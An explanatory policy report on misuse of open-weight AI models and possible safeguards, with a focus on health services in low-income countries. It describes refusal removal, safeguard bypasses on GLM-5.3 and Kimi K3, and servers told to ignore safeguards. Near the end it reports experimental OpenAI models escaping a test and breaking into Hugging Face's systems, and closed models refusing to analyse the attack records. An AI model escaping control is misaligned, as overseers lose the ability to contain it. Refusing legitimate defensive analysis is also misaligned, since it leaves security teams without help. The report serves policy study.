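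In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted learning this material even after further training on 300 million tokens of it, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A health app relies on the same ability when it gives a model the national guidelines.

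Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't fix models that people have already downloaded, and nobody can be sure of finding every dangerous passage in such large collections of text. The *International AI Safety Report* says that filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as weapons development, than against simple ones, such as offensive writing. A romance scam, for example, needs only friendly messages, which no developer could filter out and still have a useful model.

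Most honest users would lose little from filtering. A health worker who asks about malaria does not need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A public health laboratory in Malawi might need some of the missing biology, and it would lose more if developers removed whole subjects instead of narrow topics. The report gives programming as a harder case, because the same skills help people build software and attack it.

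### Making a model hard to alter

Tamper-resistant training leaves the model's knowledge in place but is meant to make refusals survive later changes to the weights. Some versions are instead designed to make the whole model deteriorate if anyone trains it for harmful purposes. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that such defences can fail against cheap, well-known methods.

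Even if this protection fails, it makes the model less useful to honest users, because defended models generally follow ordinary instructions less well. A stronger version could also block useful training. Sunbird AI needs to make large changes to a model to teach it Acholi, so a defence that blocked every change would make the model useless to it. The defence would have to block harmful training while allowing a new language, but the accidental losses described above suggest that both kinds of training can have similar effects on the weights.

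### Making a stripped model unreliable

*Fool's Gold*, by Russinovich of Microsoft, assumes that people will succeed in removing a model's refusals and tries to make the result less useful to them. The developer trains the model to behave normally until someone removes its refusals, and then to make serious errors in answers about chemical and biological weapons. The answers still look convincing, so the user can't easily tell which ones to trust.

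Seven of the eight models met the study's targets. After attackers removed their refusals, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw serious enough to make the procedure they described fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended versions of the same models.

An attacker can recover some of the correct information by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers. With 64 answers per question, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test questions on one model, and for considerably more on some others. The defense also offers no protection if an undefended copy of the same model is already public, or if the attacker has a reliable source to check the answers against. It is therefore most useful for new models, against people with little expertise.

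The defended models largely kept their ordinary abilities and their original refusals, so a health office using an unmodified one should notice little difference. The risk is greater for someone who downloads an uncensored version for an honest reason, perhaps because the original kept refusing questions about pesticide poisoning. The training targets instructions for making weapons, but a poisoning question may involve some of the same chemicals. If the errors spread to such questions, a health worker could get a confident wrong answer where the original model would have refused. Wrong instructions for handling dangerous chemicals could also injure whoever follows them or people nearby. Russinovich acknowledges that safe use would need closer control over the false answers than the study achieved.

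## How locally run models are misused

The developer of an open-weight model has no records of what people ask local copies, so researchers have to study misuse indirectly. They count uncensored models on download sites, apps that use them, and servers left open to the internet, and they read criminals' forum posts. This evidence shows how easy misuse has become, but it is much weaker evidence of how much harm has followed or whether that harm would have happened anyway.

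### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) assesses the marginal risk of open models, which is the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. If a gang sends 10,000 fraudulent messages a week with an uncensored model, but could have sent 9,000 equally convincing ones with ChatGPT, the open model has added 1,000 messages a week.

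The result depends on what the gang would otherwise have used. If OpenAI got better at catching fraud and the gang could send only 2,000 messages a week with ChatGPT, the open model would add 8,000, even though it had not changed. Weak safeguards on closed models therefore make the marginal risk of open ones look small.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. For each step, the table gives their analysis of fake sexual images of real people.

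| Step | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images by 2020 |
| Existing defences | Social media companies can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | People can fine-tune an open model to depict one particular person, and non-experts can then use it |
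| Ease of new defences | Hard, because the models run on phones and laptops, though websites can remove versions made for this purpose |
| Uncertainties | People will keep using old models even if new ones have better safeguards |

They judged the marginal risk considerable for these images but low for finding software flaws automatically. They reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that six skipped or only partly covered some of the steps. Those studies might still be right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it. Some of the paper's authors worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open models. The six steps are useful to either side of the debate, but the ratings date from 2024, and the one for software flaws now looks too low.

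### Counting uncensored models

The security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed (quantised) copies. About 57% of the models it found derive from Western models such as Llama and Gemma and 38% from Chinese ones, so a ban on either group would leave many models available.

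Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had already counted 11,598 uncensored models on the same site by July 2025. Their software identified uncensored models from their descriptions, their training data and the models they were built from. For example, a model fine-tuned on a collection of harmful answers is probably uncensored. They tested 84 of the models with harmful prompts and concluded that all were uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts, compared with 23% for a group of models with safety training, so some models on the list probably still refuse fairly often.

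Download figures for the list are a poor measure of criminal demand, because it also includes models that never had any refusals to remove. The most downloaded entry, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral. A base model has had only its original training on text, and developers often download one to build their own model on. Five of the ten most downloaded entries are base models, and together they account for about 50 million downloads, or 28% of the list's total. The second most liked entry is Perplexity's R1 1776, a politically uncensored model.

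| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| End of data collection | March 2026 | July 2025 |
| Entries on Hugging Face | 12,360, including some datasets | 11,598 |
| Share that are compressed copies | 66% | 75% |
| Apps found on GitHub | 1,643 | 229 |
| Apps labelled malicious | 411 (25%) | 14 (6%) |
| Who labelled the apps | GPT-5 | Two security professionals |

### Why copies outlast removal

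Most people who remove a model's refusals leave its distribution to others. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that published uncensored originals and 1,011 that published compressed copies. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, partly with automated software, and one of them takes requests from the public. Other people's accounts published about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

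If Hugging Face deletes the producer's account, those 1,800 copies stay online. If it also deletes the copies, people can still get many of the models from other sites, such as the library of Ollama, a free program for running models locally. Hugging Face cannot delete the copies on people's own disks. One of the three largest copiers disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but copies of the models it had spread were still circulating.

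10a Labs points out that acting against a few large copiers would affect more of the supply than acting against hundreds of small producers. This could slow the spread of new models for a while, but quantising a model takes little skill, so others could probably take over the work. A tool released in late 2025 also made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338.

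### From models to apps

A repository is a folder on a website that may have a thousand users or none. Some people also want uncensored models for harmless reasons, such as writing horror stories or testing a company's network with its permission.

The apps are closer to real use, but the two studies differ on how many are malicious. 10a Labs found apps for hacking, fraud and writing malware, and called the other 75% ambiguous. GPT-5 labelled the apps, and 10a Labs did not have people check the labels or measure the error rate. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study judged most of the apps they read to be harmless local chatbots, and all 14 that they called malicious were for erotic role-play or stories.

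Few of these apps seem to be popular. GitHub users can bookmark a project with a star, and 10a Labs' 1,643 apps had about 11,600 stars in total. The 109 apps built on one producer's models had 4,264 of these, and the rest averaged fewer than five each. Criminals may not want to bookmark their tools in public, so the low star counts are only a weak sign of low use.

Lin and colleagues also found 52 websites that let visitors use uncensored models, including 37 that offered erotic role-play and 10 that offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users, some of whom had written prompts involving child sexual abuse. The site forbids these prompts and had begun to remove them, but users kept finding ways around the rules.

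Customers of such a site use a hosted open-weight model instead of running one themselves, so an offender doesn't need a good computer. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, charges $0.20 per million input tokens for an uncensored one, about the same as the cheap models in the earlier cost comparison. The site's owner could monitor customers much as OpenAI monitors its own, but the model's developer can't force the owner to do so.

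Both studies describe the threat well by the standard of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, but neither estimates how much harm people have done with the models, or what the same people would have done without them. About 71% of the 52 websites also offered models that were closed or had safety training, so their customers often had alternatives.

### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone on the internet use the model. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 servers exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days. Many were online only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them just once, while about 23,000 servers accounted for most of the sightings.

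A server can be exposed without being misused, since its owner may be a student or a company that made a mistake. The researchers found only 201 servers, about one in 870, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. They call this a minimum because they could see the instructions on only some servers.

There is some evidence that criminals exploit open servers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Pillar Security traced an operation that searched for these servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount, while the owners paid for the hardware and electricity. This shows theft of computing power, but we can't tell from it what the buyers did with their access, or whether a cheap API account would have served them just as well.

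China had just over 30% of the servers. The other leading countries were the United States, Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom. None of the ten is a low-income country, probably because computers that can run these models are scarce in low-income countries.

A health office that runs its own server could also expose it to the internet by mistake. Strangers could then slow the service down for health workers and, if the model can search patient records, might get it to reveal them. Nearly half of the exposed servers had models that could use other software, which makes such attacks more serious. The office should keep Ollama's default setting and have health workers log in through a separate app.

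### Which models criminals prefer

Security companies that read criminal forums gave different accounts of locally run models in 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that many forum users wanted to run their own models to avoid bans and keep their work private, but were disappointed by the results. Users put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive".

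Check Point's most impressive example of AI-written malware was made with a commercial product. One developer used a paid coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance to write VoidLink, a program for breaking into and controlling Linux computers. It had more than 88,000 lines of code, and the developer finished a working version in about a week.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers January to June, reports that criminals have shifted to running customised or uncensored models on their own machines and no longer need to ask for help in public. Flashpoint collected more than 22 million posts about AI and crime, but doesn't break them down to show how many offenders had made this change.

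Flashpoint's main claim is hard to test because it concerns activity that is no longer public. Fewer public requests for help could mean that criminals have succeeded with local models, or that they have gone back to commercial models or found those easier to use. Flashpoint and Check Point both sell security services, and Flashpoint recommends the kind of forum monitoring that it sells. Check Point's account seems better supported, because it includes specific conversations and reaches a less alarming conclusion.

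Both accounts could be partly right. Check Point's evidence is from the first two months of the year, and two of the models installed by the forum users it cites dated from 2023. Newer open-weight models are far better. The task matters too, since a weak model can write a convincing email but not a program like VoidLink. Some people use both routes, as the consultant who built Mali's surveillance system did.

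### How far open models lag in hacking

When Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low, they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since compared how well open and closed models carry out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tests them on 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, and on several simulated networks. Breaking into one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

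Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* includes a second estimate, based on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a newer result from tests on three harder networks.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Various | 6–10 months |
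| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026), Epoch AI's index | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released November 2026), harder networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The July tests were easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the networks and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

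Similar lags can hide large differences in what a model can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. In 41 tests of turning a known flaw into an attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20.

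Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and attacked six recent versions of Firefox. An attacker could use this method to read files and steal passwords from anyone who opened a malicious page. The computing cost only about $1,000. This was an experiment, but it makes the 2024 rating of "low" hard to defend for current models.

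The safeguards on these models are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple methods that failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But the British and American testers, who have no such competing interest, also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

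Closed models remain more capable. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. Estimates of marginal risk should therefore compare an open model with a closed model as the public gets it, safeguards included. On that comparison, a model like GLM-5.3 could add substantial risk even though it is months behind the closed models.

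Z.ai's GLM-5 models have hundreds of billions of weights, so most attackers would have to rent processors or use a hosted copy. The companies that provide these services could look for signs of an attack, although many check little beyond payment.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months, which gives defenders time to use the closed models to find and fix software flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A hospital in Kigali benefits only if it installs the fixes. A health office with one part-time technician may take longer to do this than a large bank, and many cheap phones stop receiving security updates after a few years. People in low-income countries could therefore remain exposed to an attack long after richer users are safe from it.

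Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3, an open model, can also help people secure their systems. Anthropic gave its first model with such capabilities only to selected partners, and a district hospital is unlikely to be one of them. GLM-5.3 may be the best tool such a hospital can get, if the hospital has someone who can act on the results.

### Sexual images and child abuse material

A lag of several months makes no difference for fake sexual images, because image models that people downloaded years ago are good enough to cause serious harm. Image models are also much smaller than the leading language models, and Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. An offender needs only a few photographs of the victim, often from social media, and can threaten to send the fake images to the victim's family.

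AI-generated images of child sexual abuse create a further problem for the police. Investigators and websites find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints with a shared database. A newly generated image isn't in the database, so somebody has to look at it. Investigators may then spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist, or fail to realise that a real child is in danger.

Closed models can cause the same harm if their safeguards are poor. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Open image models added little risk during those 11 days, because Grok could already produce such images. Their marginal risk is much larger over several years, because xAI could restrict the feature after the outcry, but nobody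 can restrict a model that is already on an offender's laptop.

UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries, mostly middle-income ones, said someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes within the previous year. The figure doesn't distinguish between open models, closed models and commercial "undressing" apps, which may use either. Models already in circulation can't be recalled, so acting against those apps and removing the images quickly would probably help victims more than restricting new open models.

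### Fraud

Fraud doesn't need an advanced model, and computing is a trivial part of its cost. The Chinese dating-app studio that used Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. At 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per message, that many would cost about $340 with the hosted Llama 4 from the earlier comparison and $354 with GPT-6 Luna, so a scammer has little reason to choose one over the other on price.

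A local model helps a scammer mainly because no provider can close the scammer's account. This matters more when providers of closed models detect fraud quickly. The dating-app studio deceived thousands of people before Anthropic caught it, so an open model would have helped it little. A gang that loses its accounts every few days would gain much more from running a model locally.

Voice cloning may do more harm in places where people send money by phone. Free software can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, and a scammer can use it to pose as a relative in trouble and ask for an immediate mobile-money payment. Closed voice services can require proof that the speaker consented, but someone with a downloaded model can skip that step. Kapoor and colleagues included voice-cloning scams among the seven kinds of misuse they reviewed.

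### Offenders and victims in low-income countries

Misuse by people in low-income countries is a different problem from harm to people who live there. A scammer in a low-income country may target pensioners in Canada, and a gang in a richer country may target mobile-money users in Malawi. Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues counted offenders or victims by country. SentinelLABS counted servers by country, but a server's location is weak evidence of who uses it.

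The best-documented misuse in a low-income country is the surveillance system in Mali, where both its operators and its targets were based. It is a fairly clear example of marginal risk, because local models kept it running after Anthropic's ban. But one case can't show how common such misuse is, and a state intelligence service has far more money than most offenders.

Offenders with little money face the same obstacles to running a local model as the health office does. Cheap hosted models, including uncensored ones, remove most of these obstacles for anyone with an internet connection and a way to pay. Poverty therefore may not prevent misuse, and local models may not account for most of the misuse in poor countries.

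Evidence about victims is also thin. In Interpol's 2025 assessment of cybercrime in Africa, 60% of African member countries reported a rise in sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. The figure doesn't separate real images from AI-generated ones. It also covers countries at several income levels and depends on victims going to the police, which many will not do.

Models that write well in local languages could change who gets scammed. A foreign gang that couldn't write convincing Kinyarwanda used to need a local accomplice, and better models reduce that need. Fine-tuned open models could add most to this risk in languages such as Acholi, which the closed models handle poorly. But local scammers already speak these languages, and a small language community offers a foreign gang few targets. The added harm is probably small compared with the benefit of a model that can answer people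 in their own language, but nobody seems to have measured that harm.

Mobile operators receive complaints about fraudulent texts and calls, and could record the language of each one and whether the sender or caller was abroad. If foreign scams in Kinyarwanda rose soon after the release of a good open Kinyarwanda model, while scams in similar languages without such a model did not, that would be some evidence of marginal risk. Police could add to this evidence by recording which models they find on seized computers and phones.

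## Arrangements that combine local use with safeguards

The developer of a closed model can monitor it for misuse, but a health worker with no signal can't use it. She can use a local model, but nobody can see what other people do with their copies. Six arrangements are meant to combine local use with safeguards against misuse. Some are services already in operation, while others are signed agreements or proposals.

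### Subsidised API access

The simplest arrangement is for a developer or donor to pay some of the API bill. The safeguards stay in place, but users still need an internet connection.

In February 2026, Rwanda's government and Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum of this kind, covering health, education and the public sector. Government developers get Claude, training and API credits. The memorandum also includes an earlier education deal that provides 2,000 paid Claude licences for teachers. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the memorandum as a framework for cooperation, so it may not bind either side to much.

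Horizon 1000 is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and support, aiming to reach 1,000 African clinics by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). It starts in Rwanda, and HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries. In July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described a pilot and a plan. Amazon has also committed cloud and AI credits to health projects, and Kenyan providers are among the participants, according to Whitehead's *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects* (2026).

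Vota (2026), in *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not*, asks where Horizon 1000's model will run, who will keep any version adapted to Rwandan data, and who will pay in 2029. The $50 million comes to $50,000 per clinic. At the prices used earlier, ten health workers at one clinic would spend about $2 a month on GPT-6 Luna, or $168 on Claude Fable 5.2. The API bill will therefore be a serious problem only if the clinics come to depend on a leading model. Training and technical support will probably cost more.

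A harder problem is that credits work with only one supplier. In *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, George (2026) compares them to aid that recipients had to spend on the donor country's goods, a restriction that the OECD estimated could raise project costs by 15–30%. In May, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation pledged $200 million over four years, and Anthropic's half consists of Claude credits and technical support. George also notes that the public announcement of Rwanda's agreement omits how data will be handled, what Claude will cost once the credits run out, and what rights Rwanda has if it leaves. The agreement itself may cover these points, but Rwanda can protect itself either way by keeping its guidelines, test questions and patient records in formats that work with any model.

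Some subsidies go directly to individuals. Google's *Partnering with Cassava Technologies to bring Gemini to millions across Africa* describes an offer that gives eligible users the Gemini app without data charges and a six-month trial of a paid plan. Text exchanges use so little data that the free data saves most people only a few cents a month. It helps more with voice and pictures, or when someone has no data left.

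### Proposals for sharing AI's benefits

These schemes are small-scale forms of AI benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers three things that rich countries and AI companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI.

By one calculation, a $20 monthly subscription costs at least 20% of average annual income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less there, as some streaming and software firms do, but people in rich countries might use VPNs to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise access. The US Export-Import Bank already finances purchases of American AI by poorer countries, but it authorised less than $8 million for these purchases between January 2020 and September 2023.

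Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may value cash more than credits because they can spend it on anything. A clinic with $50,000 might buy phones and solar panels first and still have enough left for a cheap API. But credits cost an AI company less than their list price to provide, so it is likely to be more generous with credits than with cash. A donor can also threaten to withdraw either cash or credits to pressure the recipient on an unrelated matter.

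### A national or regional service with monitoring

A government, university or company can run open-weight models on servers in its own region and offer them through an API. It can accept mobile money, filter requests, ban abusive accounts and choose models that handle local languages.

India, a lower-middle-income country, has run Bhashini since 2022. The service offers translation and speech recognition in Indian languages, largely with openly released models. *Kenya's Fikra API brings AI inference to African developers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a company in Kenya sells model access to African developers and takes payment through M-Pesa, the country's main mobile-money system. This removes the need for an international bank card. A health office would have to ask the company which models it runs, where its processors are and how it handles misuse.

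Customers of some African services still depend on foreign developers. IntelliNews' *Cassava launches Africa's first telecom AI exchange linking OpenAI, Google and Anthropic* describes a marketplace that offers closed models through mobile operators. The American developers can still withdraw those models. Other plans have not yet produced a service. GSMA (2025) announced that operators and researchers would develop African language models together. Whitehead (2026), in *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*, reports a signed partnership to improve access to computing.

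Rwanda could probably afford a national AI service. The Gates Foundation has pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for an AI Scaling Hub there. At the commercial price used earlier, hosted Llama 4 for all 60,000 community health workers would cost about $360,000 over the same period. Running its own servers would cost Rwanda more, particularly if they sat idle at night. Several countries could share servers. Vota argues that countries would get better terms from large technology companies by negotiating together.

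Monitoring offers limited protection, since a scammer banned from the service can still download the same weights. Honest users may also fear that a government operator is reading their questions. The operator could reassure them by keeping records only briefly and letting an independent body audit every search of those records.

### Closed models on servers inside the country

A developer can also install a closed model on a customer's servers without letting the customer copy it. Google has sold Gemini this way since August 2025, including a version that runs without an internet connection. Its early customers included Singaporean government agencies and Liquid C2, part of the African technology group Cassava.

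The developer first has to make sure that the server will protect the weights. It does this through attestation, which works in four steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to read.
2. When the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the key.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
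4. If they match, the developer sends a second key, which unlocks the weights.

Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. They stay encrypted in main memory, and the processor decrypts them only in a protected area that the server's owner can't see into. It can hide users' questions from the owner in the same way.

This arrangement keeps patients' questions in Rwanda and would keep working if foreign internet links were cut. It doesn't help a village without a signal, and it needs expensive hardware. The developer can also no longer see misuse unless the customer sends back records, which would defeat much of the purpose, so the customer has to do the monitoring.

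The developer's government can still interfere. In January 2025 the United States announced a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Brookings notes that the rule exempted 18 allies, none of them African. The United States withdrew it that May, but a similar rule could stop a developer from installing its newest model in Kigali.

### Old chips and cheap phones

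Attestation can't cover most of the hardware already in use, because full protection requires a chip designed for it. Gomes accepts that older chips will keep running for years with few or no controls. Poor countries often buy used equipment, so they may be among the last to get chips that support attestation.

Protection has also worked mainly on ordinary processors, which run large models slowly. In one test that Gomes cites, a model with 1.5 billion weights wrote about 26 tokens a second inside a protected area, which is fast enough for one person, but graphics processors were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary ones. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips offer confidential computing, but the $2,000 consumer card from the earlier cost example does not.

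Phones usually have a protected area for data such as passwords and payment keys, but it is too small to hold a language model, which takes up a gigabyte or more. Many phones can at least attest that nobody has altered their operating system. A health app could require this check, but that would lock out health workers whose second-hand phones run modified or outdated software.

Attestation normally needs a connection too. Gomes suggests that chips could instead hold a licence that they check themselves. Someone would renew the licence online or deliver a new one by hand, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence expired. That would suit a hospital with occasional internet access, but a hospital cut off by a war could lose its model when it most needed it. Whoever issues the licences could also turn models off, much as Fable 5 was turned off. Gomes therefore wants several parties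 to approve any shutdown, and regional bodies such as the African Union to run the checks.

None of this controls models that are already public, because people can run those on any chip with enough memory.

### Downloads for verified users

A developer can give the weights only to people it has vetted. *Beyond the Binary* proposes this for models that are too dangerous to publish but useful to researchers. It cites medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check who researchers are and how they will protect the data.

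Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Academics can apply for the weights for non-commercial use but may not share them.

Leaks are the obvious danger. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. The risk grows with the number of users. If 200 institutions each had an independent 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 87%. UK Biobank now has most researchers analyse its data on a hosted platform instead of downloading it.

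A district health office would be unlikely to pass the vetting, but a ministry might, and it could then run the model for every district. The ministry could remove the model's refusals without the developer knowing, so the developer would rely on a contract and the ministry's own controls.

### Small open models and large closed ones

Some developers publish small models and keep their most capable ones behind an API. Google does this with Gemma and Gemini. Sunbird AI's use of Gemma in Uganda shows that the arrangement already helps people in a low-income country.

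OpenAI did the same in August 2025, when it published the weights of two gpt-oss models while keeping GPT-5 closed. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as good as possible at hacking and dangerous biology. They judged that even this version fell short of the company's "high" risk level. This is a much better test than checking whether a model refuses, because it measures how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

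The arrangement does little about fraud or fake sexual images, because small models are good enough for both. It also offers less protection over time, since models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card reach the level of the best models within about a year.

### A local model with a guard and a hosted backup

In the last arrangement, a guard model on the phone checks each question and a small local model answers the easy ones. The app sends hard questions to a hosted model when the phone has a connection. The World Economic Forum article on open weights recommends a similar split, in which small models handle sensitive data and larger ones are reserved for harder tasks.

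Apple has offered a version of this arrangement since October 2024. A small model on the phone handles simple requests, and Apple's servers handle harder ones. The phone uses attestation to check that a server is running software Apple has published for inspection. At launch, the only iPhones that supported it were the 15 Pro models and the iPhone 16 range, which few community health workers own.

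A cheap phone could run only a much weaker version. Microsoft's Phi-4 has 14 billion weights, which take up 7 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Even Phi-4-mini needs about 1.9 gigabytes, probably too much for a $40 phone, though Vota considers Phi-4 on such a phone the right design for a Rwandan health worker. A local model and a guard with 1 billion weights each would together need 1 gigabyte.

The app also has to recognise which questions are hard, and small models often give wrong answers confidently. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 questions are hard, the app spots 80% of these, and the phone has a connection 70% of the time. The hosted model then answers 56 of the hard questions. For the 24 that the app spots while the phone is offline, it can show the emergency guidelines and tell the health worker to call a clinic. The 20 that the app misses get an ordinary-looking answer from the small model,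 which may be wrong.

The health office can reduce this risk by sending every question, easy or hard, to the hosted model whenever there is a connection. The local model then answers only the 300 questions that arrive offline. About 30 of those are hard, and the app misses six instead of 20. A cheap hosted model is also faster than the phone and costs a fraction of a cent per question, so the main reason to answer locally while online is privacy.

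The office could lock the phones so that health workers can't remove the guard, but anyone who installs the same open-weight models on their own phone can leave it out. The office should also test the guard after any fine-tuning, which can damage it. The app could store offline questions and upload them later so that the office can check for mistakes and misuse, though that would reduce privacy.

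### Does restriction push people to unmonitored tools?

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models can backfire if people have no governed alternative. They may use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign clouds or switch to suppliers outside Western rules. He expects subsidised access to monitored services would keep more of them where someone can audit their use, although determined offenders would still leave. He himself prefers publishing weights widely and building the controls into chips.

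The argument is plausible, but much of his evidence is about other things. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that well-funded buyers will evade export controls. We can't infer from it how many chips the controls stopped, or what a clinic would do if it couldn't download a model.

He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. Suspicion is weak evidence, and the figure counts organisations rather than employees. More importantly, popular public tools such as ChatGPT run on their providers' servers, so the providers can see this use even though employers may not be able to.

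Gomes's third piece of evidence is that Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models. That number grew while developers were largely free to publish, so restrictions on publishing can't have caused the growth.

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is a better test of Gomes's claim that people evade restrictions. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the ban was followed by a significant increase in the use of tools for bypassing blocks, which supports the claim. But people who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still using a model that OpenAI could monitor.

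The argument is stronger for offenders. Some already want local models in order to avoid bans, and Mali's surveillance system kept running after Anthropic's ban because it used them. Most honest users with a connection can switch to a cheap hosted model. People who have no signal, or whose language the hosted models handle badly, can't switch and might lose AI altogether if a restriction covered small models.

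Researchers could test this when a company starts offering its API in a new country. If Gomes is right, downloads of open-weight models there should grow more slowly than in similar countries where the API is still unavailable.

### Setting a danger threshold

Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce risk when a model has extreme capabilities. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, makes the main case for such limits. It proposes that developers test each model for specific threats, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and publish the weights only if the model is safe enough. Most models could stay open. A model found too dangerous to publish would go only to vetted researchers or stay on the developer's servers.

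The paper's main argument is that nobody can recall published weights, so waiting for proof of harm would mean acting too late. It proposes that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons.

A threshold works only if all the leading developers respect it. The paper contrasts Anthropic, which flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk in 2025, with DeepSeek, which had published a model with higher general benchmark scores. General scores are a poor measure of danger, as the paper partly concedes, but hacking now provides a clearer example. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners in June 2026, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

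Limits can also hurt defenders. According to the World Economic Forum article, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Leading closed models refused to analyse the attack records, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2. A closed model with special access for security teams could have done this too, but a district hospital might not get that access.

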